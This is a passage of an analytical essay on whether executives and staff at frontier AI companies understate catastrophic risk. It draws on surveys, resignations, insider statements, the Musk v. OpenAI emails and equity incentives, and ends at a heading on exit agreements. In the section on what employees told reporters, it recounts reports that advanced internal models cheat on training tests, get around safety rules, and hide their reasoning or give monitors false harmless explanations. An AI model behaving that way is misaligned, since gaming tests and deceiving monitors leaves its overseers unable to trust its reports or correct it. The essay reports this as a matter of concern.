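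RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted 3,718 answers to a broader question, what concerned researchers about AI, and found that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. Deliberate misuse by criminals or members of the public made up 10.6% of the answers. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still mention fraud first when asked what is worrying about AI.

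*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) describes a survey by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. GovAI contacted 92 leading experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies building human-level AI should do. According to GovAI's *New Survey*, these companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Almost everyone agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it and let outsiders audit it. On average, company employees agreed with the statements slightly more than respondents from academia and civil society did.

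That result seems to conflict with the idea that working for an AI company makes people complacent. But GovAI chose its participants for their expertise, and a safety expert at OpenAI may think very differently from an engineer there. It is also easier to agree that a company should do something than to support a law that would fine it for failing to, as the dispute over SB 1047 showed.

### Company researchers and academics in 2025

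*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on anonymous interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The study included no frontier-company executives.

Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how close it was. Most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The four former employees had mixed views. Former employees might sound more alarmed if current staff were understating their concern out of fear of their employers, but four people are far too few to test this.

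Participants gave several reasons for the divide. One former company researcher thought insiders no longer trusted arguments about the technology's limits because they had watched it improve quickly and had seen earlier arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support for the idea that people disagree because they have different information. The AI experts in its survey who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the cause could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

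Other participants described pressure mostly on academics. A company researcher said leaders raised these dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said such discussions were "encouraged by the top" at the companies, while academics feared losing funding if they joined in. A PhD student said an academic who brought up runaway self-improvement risked looking like a crackpot. Academics may therefore be understating their concern at least as much as company employees are.

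Some interview participants also said that firm believers in powerful AI tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants thought the companies had an incentive to exaggerate, because they answer to investors.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 (14%) took part, ten of them through personal connections or recommendations. They wanted a range of views from people who had thought about the subject, which is a sensible way to collect arguments but doesn't reliably show how common each opinion is. A manager who encourages debate inside the company may still object when an employee continues it in a newspaper.

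Several other surveys are less helpful because they compare the wrong groups. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults, but the results Wiblin discusses compare experts with the public. In February 2026, 59 leading people in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were attending a meeting about such risks, so they were more worried than AI researchers in general, and the published results did not separate company employees from the rest.

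### The Movchan Agency survey

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey that newspapers and websites reported in October 2026. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. The survey also found that 72% would support a pause in developing AI capabilities.

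This would be the best evidence so far of pressure on speech if these workers were employees of frontier companies. But depending on the survey's definition, an "AI worker" could be an Anthropic researcher or someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. The result also depends on how many people answered and how the organisers found them, since an invitation to talk about being silenced at work would attract people who felt silenced.

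The study came from Movchan Agency, a public relations firm based in the United Kingdom that gets press coverage for technology companies. Such a firm benefits when journalists repeat a dramatic statistic and name the firm as its source. In July, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that Movchan had been misleading journalists by writing to them as invented employees. The portrait of one, "June Barton", still carried the watermark of a website that generates faces.

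The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, said that the firm had bought ready-made email accounts, with names and pictures, as a temporary measure after its own messages stopped getting through, and promised that it would not happen again. But Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that journalists found messages of this kind from 2025, though its writer had also received many legitimate pitches from the firm. This does not show that the agency invented its survey, but it is a good reason not to take the numbers on trust.

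Even with a perfect sample, the question would not measure fear of catastrophe, because the 82% would include an engineer who noticed that a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy and said nothing. If the 42% and 40% are shares of those who had kept quiet, then roughly a third of all respondents had stayed silent for fear of blacklisting and about a third for fear over their equity, with some probably giving both reasons. Those would be large shares in a representative sample of OpenAI or Anthropic employees. Without such a sample, the survey is very weak evidence. It suggests only that some people who work with AI say they have these fears, which the anonymous signatures on the two employee letters had already made likely.

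### Executives and staff in the same survey

The closest thing to a comparison between executives and other employees comes from companies that use AI. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 office workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives (Fortune, 2026). In HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work*, which appears to cover the same survey, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical behaviour by AI because they feared retaliation. HRreview also describes a widening gap between what leaders perceive and what employees experience.

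Such a gap would fit some Anthropic and OpenAI employees' complaint that their leaders had lost touch with safety risks. An executive who never hears about a problem may sincerely believe it is rare. But the survey didn't ask about catastrophe, and a retailer's staff know nothing about unreleased frontier models.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who report problems, opened an anonymous survey to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The survey asked what concerns people might raise, what stops them and how their companies deal with such concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved it. Respondents were self-selected, and the survey was not designed to compare companies.

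AIWI also had to keep out impostors without identifying its respondents. It planned to control access to the survey and ask questions that only someone inside an AI company would be likely to answer correctly. It promised to collect no metadata, meaning records such as when and from where someone connects, but it also said it would monitor metadata on how people completed the survey to catch false entries. These promises may be compatible if the monitored data cannot identify anyone, but the apparent contradiction might still deter nervous employees from responding.

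### A survey that could measure the gap

None of these surveys compares the risk estimates of executives and technical staff at the same frontier company. Researchers could make that comparison by inviting every executive at the six companies on AIWI's list, along with a random sample of each company's technical staff. A university would hold the answers and a separate organisation would hold the names, so that nobody could match the two. The companies would see neither. The organisation would send each person a single-use code to prevent outsiders from taking part. With perhaps ten executives in each company, even average answers by company could reveal what one person said, so the researchers would publish only results combined across companies.

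Both groups would need to answer exactly the same question, such as "What is the probability that, before 2040, AI kills at least a billion people or permanently ends human control over the future?" The survey could also ask what figure respondents would give a reporter from a national newspaper. The difference between a person's two answers would roughly measure the pressure to change what they say publicly. Broad questions about equity, such as whether it makes up more than half of someone's wealth, would help test for motivated belief. The survey should ask about particular laws separately. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests asking researchers in what circumstances they would act on their concerns, which would show whether a high estimate affects what they would do.

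The number of people required depends on how much their estimates vary. Among the 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was about 24 percentage points. Suppose it is 25 among both executives and staff. The usual formula for comparing two averages is

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²**

where n is the number of people in each group, s is the standard deviation and d is the gap to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that is. For a gap of ten points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 100, or 98 people in each group.

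Detecting smaller gaps requires surveying many more people. So does asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone puts the risk at 10% or more, because the answer gives less information than a number.

| What the survey compares | Gap to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 10 points | 98 |
| Average estimate of the risk | 5 points | 392 |
| Share who put the risk at 10% or more (50% of staff, 40% of executives) | 10 points | 385 |

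Finding 98 staff would be easy, but the six companies may not have 98 executives between them. A larger sample of staff can partly make up for a shortage of executives. With 60 executives, the survey would need 268 staff, or about 45 from each company. But with 49 executives or fewer, no number of staff would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap.

Some employees will not trust any promise of anonymity, but a survey can protect them by having each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful, but the overall share can still be estimated. If 65% of people say yes to a question about whether the risk is at least 10%, about 50 percentage points of that come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real share is about 15 out of 50,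 or 30%. This method needs a much larger sample. Detecting the gap in the last row of the table would take 1,247 people in each group instead of 385, so the method could compare engineers with different amounts of equity but not engineers with executives.

A large sample would not correct for who chooses to reply. If a fifth of a company's engineers were very worried, and 60% of them answered the survey but only 30% of the other engineers did, a third of the replies would come from very worried people. That 13-point error is larger than the gap the survey is meant to detect, and inviting ten times as many engineers would not reduce it. The researchers would have to follow up with those who did not answer, perhaps with a single question that takes a minute, and check whether late replies differ from early ones. They would need to be especially persistent with the executives. If a dozen of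 the 60 declined, the remaining 48 would be too few for the comparison, and those who declined might be the ones whose private and public estimates differed most.

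## Statements made after leaving, in confidence or in private documents

Without a proper survey of executives and staff, readers can look at what insiders said after resigning, to reporters who promised not to name them, or in emails and diaries that later came out in court. Candour was less risky than usual in these settings, so if pressure makes insiders understate the danger, they should sound more worried there than in their official roles.

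### Before and after resigning

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk. In March, while still working there, he had told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and added that this was all he would say. He later put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He seems to have been holding back in March, though he may simply have been more worried by May, because he had recently changed his mind about the technology. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. After leaving, he said Google had acted very responsibly.

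Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ran the company's team for controlling superintelligence. In July 2023 they wrote on OpenAI's website that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had been free to discuss extinction while at OpenAI, and on leaving he added a complaint about the company, of the kind its exit agreements were designed to discourage. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic to do similar work, so he evidently thought a company could build such systems responsibly.

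In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". In the letter, Sharma blamed a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, so the warning is hard to read as an estimate of AI risk. An OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. Hieu Pham, who worked at OpenAI and had not resigned, made the plainest statement about catastrophe that week: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Axios added that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology safely.

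In these cases, leaving affected what people said about their employers more than what they said about AI. Hinton is a partial exception, since he became more specific about the danger after he left.

### People who left without sounding an alarm

Sutskever resigned in the same week as Leike, after disputes over safety and a failed attempt to remove Altman. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build general AI that was "both safe and beneficial". But before he left, he had sent the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He discussed the memo in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A resignation message can therefore be less candid than what the same person said privately while still employed. Sutskever later founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence.

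Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI to start a competitor in 2021 (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). They left on publicly friendly terms, but more than five years later Amodei told Bloomberg that he had gone because of distrust and dishonesty (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). By then he had little to fear from OpenAI, but as the head of a rival he had a commercial reason to criticise it.

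Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind in June 2026. In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made headlines, Turner wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that working out how to stop it had been "literally my day job". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected this post with others like it. Coxon had left OpenAI a few months before he left Anthropic, apparently without attracting notice. Newspapers have little reason to cover researchers who change jobs quietly, so the famous resignations make leaving with a warning seem much more common than it is.

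Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, returned in September 2026 to join its board and safety committee. Axios reported that he wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". We might expect a director's duties to the company to make him more guarded, but OpenAI presumably knew his views when it appointed him, and a new director may feel freer to speak than one who has spent years defending the company's decisions.

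### Coxon's charges against OpenAI and Anthropic

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Coxon, who was 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months, although TechSpot (2026) reported that he moved there in July.

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them and kept racing anyway. If he was right, making staff understand the danger is not enough to slow a company down.

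His evidence against Anthropic was weaker than his language suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it would do so later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that colleagues were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing on.

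Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post. In the model from the first section, this difference would be a negative shift. But Coxon named nobody and gave no example of someone who gave a reporter a lower estimate than they gave a colleague. An executive could also choose calmer words in public without changing the estimate.

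In the week before Coxon resigned, Altman told Bloomberg Television that people were uneasy about AI partly because the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining its benefits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. In *Fortune* the same month, he said AI could escape human control. Both statements may have been sincere, but someone who saw only the television interview could have concluded that the industry's main problem was publicity.

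Some people suspected Coxon of marketing Anthropic by making its technology sound powerful. He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, and his warning could have lowered its value. His critics also noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) considers this an ordinary press embargo. The timing does show that Coxon planned his exit to have an effect.

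Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing helped, because Americans had turned against data centres that year and were readier to hear bad news about AI. He also points out that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true. The size of the audience is therefore not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

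Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, thinks Coxon was wrong about extinction. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think. He also defended Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee or a political operative. A person can report colleagues' beliefs accurately even if those beliefs are mistaken.

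### Colleagues who agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs

Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, backed Coxon within hours and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. TechSpot adds that he thought the risk from current models was low, but worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems could improve themselves.

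Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a post that developers continue despite the danger because they have commercial incentives and believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. He said developers can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. Their plan, "insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their own successors. He also wrote that many staff desperately wanted to slow down.

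In the same post, he claims that more senior employees are more concerned. As a team leader he probably hears more from senior colleagues than a new engineer does, but he has had far less chance to observe OpenAI or Google. Even if he is right, people may not become more worried as they are promoted. Many of Anthropic's senior people joined when it was a small company founded by researchers who were afraid of AI, while later recruits joined a famous company that paid extremely well. The early employees could therefore be both more senior and more worried without having learned anything frightening in their jobs.

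Other employees agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said the sentiment was common among her peers. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "for a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

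The Palisade Research videos followed three weeks later. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his estimate of at least 10%. In another, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said the leading laboratories were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Participants insisted that their fears were sincere, according to The Jerusalem Post. They also said their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. If so, ambitious engineers may have a reason to avoid talking about extinction even if their companies don't forbid it.

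These statements are good evidence that employees can talk about catastrophe without resigning. Hubinger's post embarrassed Anthropic weeks before it sold shares to the public, yet Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead in late November. But safety researchers may have more freedom to speak than, for example, product engineers, because warning about danger is close to their job.

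Zvi Mowshowitz called the wave of replies a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it once they see others doing so. Axios' reporting gives this some support, since its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders for months and heard them become increasingly "spooked". But several of the people who replied had hidden very little. Marks had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Wolfe had signed it with a public comment. Others may have been caught up in the excitement. Coxon's resignation probably made existing concern much more visible, and may also have created a little new concern.

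The companies' official responses were much blander. Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's press office offered this reassurance in the same week that its alignment lead publicly discussed the end of humanity, and their different jobs explain much of the contrast.

The chief executive then sided with the researchers, telling CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the same day that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. This is a remarkable statement from an executive because it supports the suspicion that companies have told the public less than they believed. It also suits Amodei, whose company has a reputation for being franker than its rivals.

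Amodei did not fully agree with Coxon. Coxon thought that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei had written in an essay the day before that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that the two men disagreed only about who should control the response, not about the danger. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was also unimpressed by the companies' promises. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'", he told Reuters. He thought the companies exaggerated how much they needed each other's cooperation to slow down.

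### What employees told reporters in confidence

*Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published in late November, gave the fullest account of what insiders say anonymously. Mills's sources described a debate about whether Anthropic and OpenAI should stop releasing their most powerful models and use them only internally. Some insiders thought researchers could still find a way to control such models. Others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

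The sources also said they were alarmed by models cheating and concealing it. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety rules. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid the reasoning that developers read to catch this, or wrote a false, harmless explanation for whoever was monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

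Executives had said some of this publicly. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on development, Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The employees and executives were clearly worried about the same problem, but the anonymous account was more alarming because it described models already defeating the monitoring that Pachocki had said was getting weaker.

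They differed more sharply over the executives themselves, whom some employees considered out of touch and too likely to put profit first. Mills does not say how many of her sources made each complaint, or which company they worked for. The complaints are also judgements about what executives think, and an engineer who sees an executive approve a model can only guess whether the executive understood the danger.

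An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because a company's responsibility begins during training, and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denied what the employees had said about the models. Nor did either explain how executives stay informed about dangerous test results, which would have been the most useful answer to the charge that executives are out of touch.

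Anonymity protected these employees from their managers and from colleagues who might think them hysterical. It also meant they did not have to defend any exaggeration under their own names. They still took some risk by talking, which suggests they felt more strongly than most of the staff.

### Are senior people more worried, or out of touch?

Marks said that senior employees are more concerned, while some of Mills's sources said that executives do not grasp how serious the danger is. Both could be right if they meant different senior people. Suppose a company has 900 engineers who put the risk at 10% on average, 90 research leads who put it at 20%, and ten business executives who put it at 5%. The 100 senior people would average 18.5%, nearly twice the engineers' average, so Marks would be right about that company, and so would an engineer who complained that the executives were too relaxed.

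*Pacing the Frontier* offers some support for this. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, but Altman and Zuckerberg did not. Anthropic is an exception, because its chief executive signed and is a former safety researcher.

The difference may instead be between companies. Coxon thought people at Anthropic, where Marks works, understood the stakes, but that many people at OpenAI did not. If most of the complaints about executives came from OpenAI, they would not conflict with what Marks has seen. Mills attributes the complaints only to employees of frontier companies, so her report doesn't show which companies they worked for.

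An executive can also be more worried than most engineers about AI in general but less aware of what is happening in the company's own tests. Such an executive might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still never have read an example of a model inventing a cover story. The sources may also have been reacting to newer events, because they spoke more than two months after Marks did, and recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

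Employees may also be judging executives by their actions. An executive who puts the risk at 2% might carry on because it seems small, while one who puts it at 20% might carry on because a less careful rival could otherwise win. Both would approve the same training run, and an engineer watching could easily conclude that neither was taking the danger seriously.

This last explanation seems the most plausible because it also fits the account of Coxon, who worked at both companies and heard executives express fear in private. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are not worried. The explanation fits the employees' fear about profit too, since people can choose profit over safety while knowing the risks. Mills could test it by asking her sources which executives they had in mind, and whether those executives had dismissed the evidence, never seen it, or accepted it and gone ahead.

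### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

In his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, Musk accused the other founders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had paid for. The case made public many emails and notes that the founders had written years earlier. These documents show what some of them told each other about danger and money before they were running rival companies.

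On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange. A month later, Altman suggested building the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called the version of the future "that seems the safest" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

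Altman was saying much the same about the danger in public. The table compares the founders' public and private words on four subjects.

| Subject | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Altman, 2015: AI will probably lead to the end of the world | Altman to Musk, 2015: nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first |
| Regulation | Altman's blog, 2015: governments should regulate superhuman AI | Altman to Musk, 2015: the project would "aggressively support all regulation" |
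| Openness | OpenAI's launch, 2015: it will strongly encourage researchers to publish | Sutskever to Musk and others, 2016: OpenAI should share less as it gets closer to building AI |
| Money | OpenAI's launch, 2015: it does not need to generate a financial return | Brockman's notes, 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" |

On danger and regulation, the private words match the public ones. On openness and money, they do not.

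In his email about openness, Sutskever worried that if AI suddenly became very powerful, published research would help unscrupulous people build an unsafe version. He concluded that OpenAI could stop sharing its science later, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The founders advertised openness and kept the safety concern private, so researchers who joined because of OpenAI's public promises did not know that its leaders expected to become more secretive.

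The private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are the closest thing in the case to a record of someone's unguarded thoughts. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over control, he wrote about getting away from Musk and asked himself what would make him a billionaire. Two months later, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit if they were going to turn it into a company three months later. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted his notes in her order sending the case to trial. Brockman testified at trial that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

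OpenAI argues that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively, and its *The truth Elon left out* includes a longer passage in which the founders discuss several options, including letting Musk pursue AI inside Tesla. The Decoder adds that Brockman described his own wealth as a "secondary consideration". The notes also show him worrying about whether an assurance was honest, which a cynical person might not have done. They are strong evidence that he was thinking about money when he made decisions about the company's structure, but they do not show that money changed his opinion of how dangerous AI was.

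The founders also feared each other. In an email titled "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over general AI, even though OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AI "dictatorship". Musk told them to either do something on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. In public statements, companies rarely mention the risk that one of their own leaders could use AI to become a dictator.

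Musk privately urged OpenAI to move faster, telling it in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to a timeline that OpenAI published. He had been calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat since 2014. His advice was consistent with that view if he thought the main danger was that Google would win. In April 2026 he testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic's staff justified racing in much the same way in 2026, with different rivals in mind.

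These documents are imperfect evidence of private belief. Altman was asking Musk, who was rich and already feared AI, to support a project, so he had a reason to stress the danger even in a private email. Both sides in the lawsuit also released documents that helped them. But Musk's lawyers would have wanted to find a founder privately mocking the idea that AI was dangerous, and the best-known evidence they produced was about money and control. That makes it less likely that the founders invented their fears for the public.

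Some readers were struck by how little there is about safety in the emails. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* concluded that the founders never seriously discussed how their plans would affect the world. Another thought this was overstated, since Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk. The founders may also have had conversations about safety that they didn't write down.

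Almost all of these emails date from before OpenAI had a product to sell or investors to reassure. They show that its founders were sincerely worried about AI when they had very little to lose by it. The messages executives sent each other in the summer of 2026, when AI agents were breaking into other companies and share sales were approaching, would be a much better test of how sincere their worry is.

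## How money and legal duties bear on each group

Executives' recent messages to one another are mostly private, but public records show much of what they and their staff could gain or lose by speaking. Share grants, exit contracts, securities law and lawsuits pressure particular people to keep quiet or to disclose more than they would like. Even a large, well-documented incentive may not have changed what anyone said.

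### Shares that staff have yet to earn or sell

An engineer's biggest potential loss is the shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over. In a common American arrangement, shares vest over four years, and none vest until the employee has passed an initial waiting period called a cliff. An engineer promised $4 million of shares on these terms, with a one-year cliff, would get nothing if dismissed after 11 months, $1 million after 12 months and $2 million after two years. Someone thinking of criticising the company therefore has a strong reason to wait until the cliff has passed.

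OpenAI used to make new employees wait the standard 12 months before any of their shares vested. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and later dropped it for new recruits, according to Fortune (2025). The change was meant to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. OpenAI was competing for talent and probably had bold research in mind rather than public criticism, but the change lowers the financial risk of both. There is no published evidence that new recruits became more outspoken.

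Employees of a private company cannot easily sell even their vested shares, because the shares have no public market. They usually wait for the company to arrange a sale. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) describes a sale in which about 400 people could each sell up to $10 million of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026), more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. The others received roughly $8 million each on average.

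Fore (2026) reported in February, in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee, the most of any technology startup in history. Because employees keep receiving new shares, someone who has already sold millions of dollars' worth can still lose a great deal by leaving.

According to Fore (2026), Anthropic employees held about $232 billion of equity at the offer price, an average of $44 million each. A few hundred early recruits raise that average, so the typical employee had much less. If, as Cameron reported, about 2,800 of the 5,300 employees had more than $10 million, the median was a little above $10 million.

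Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% a few months later, after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. At least 55% of their stock would remain exposed to the share price for longer.

This wealth can make an employee more or less willing to warn about catastrophic risk. A warning that frightened investors would cost both the employee and their colleagues money, and the colleagues might resent it. But one engineer is unlikely to lower the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion, so the greater personal risk is losing the job and any unvested shares. Someone who has already sold a few million dollars of shares can afford that loss far better than a recent recruit.

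Employees who plan to give their shares to causes such as malaria research or AI safety still have a financial incentive, because they want the shares to be worth as much as possible. Believing that Anthropic's success is good for the world therefore suits both their generosity and their financial interest. Anthropic also matches some of its employees' donations, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the programme added $2 billion to the company's costs in the third quarter of 2026.

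We don't know how much any of this affects what employees say. The Movchan Agency survey, which reported that some AI workers feared losing equity, is too unreliable to show this. A researcher could compare employees' public statements shortly before and after their vesting dates. If people tended to speak up just after a large block of shares vested, that would be good evidence that they had kept quiet for fear of losing the shares.

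### The letter that brought Altman back

The clearest case of OpenAI's staff acting together when they had money at stake came in November 2023. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By November 22 OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, with a mostly new board.

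At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead in early 2024, after he had returned. Employees who wanted to sell had a financial reason to want him back. More than nine in ten employees signed, compared with about 3% who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day.

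Money can't explain every signature. Employees who had joined that year would not yet have passed the 12-month vesting cliff, so they had no vested shares to sell. Microsoft's chief technology officer said publicly that the company would match the pay of anyone who moved. That would have reduced the loss for people who left, though it might not have replaced a large gain from the share sale.

The staff also had reasons to distrust the board, which had removed a popular chief executive and barely explained why. In their letter, they complained that directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A director who feared catastrophe might say this sincerely, because OpenAI had promised to put humanity's interests ahead of its own. Most employees heard it as a threat to their life's work and income.

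Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave several of these explanations on a podcast in May 2024. She said employees had heard that the company would collapse unless Altman returned, that some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, and that others loved their team or feared for their jobs. She also said people were afraid to oppose him. Toner had been on the losing side, so she had a reason to doubt that employees supported him freely, but she did not attribute their support to greed alone.

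Ilya Sutskever's signature is the hardest to interpret. He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. He may have changed his mind, feared the company would fall apart, or wanted to repair relations with his colleagues. His own equity was also at stake.

The letter shows that technical staff can have a strong financial interest in the same outcome as an executive, but it is poor evidence of their views on catastrophic risk. An employee who thought AI was very dangerous could have signed to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would have sent its researchers to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them.

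### OpenAI's exit agreements

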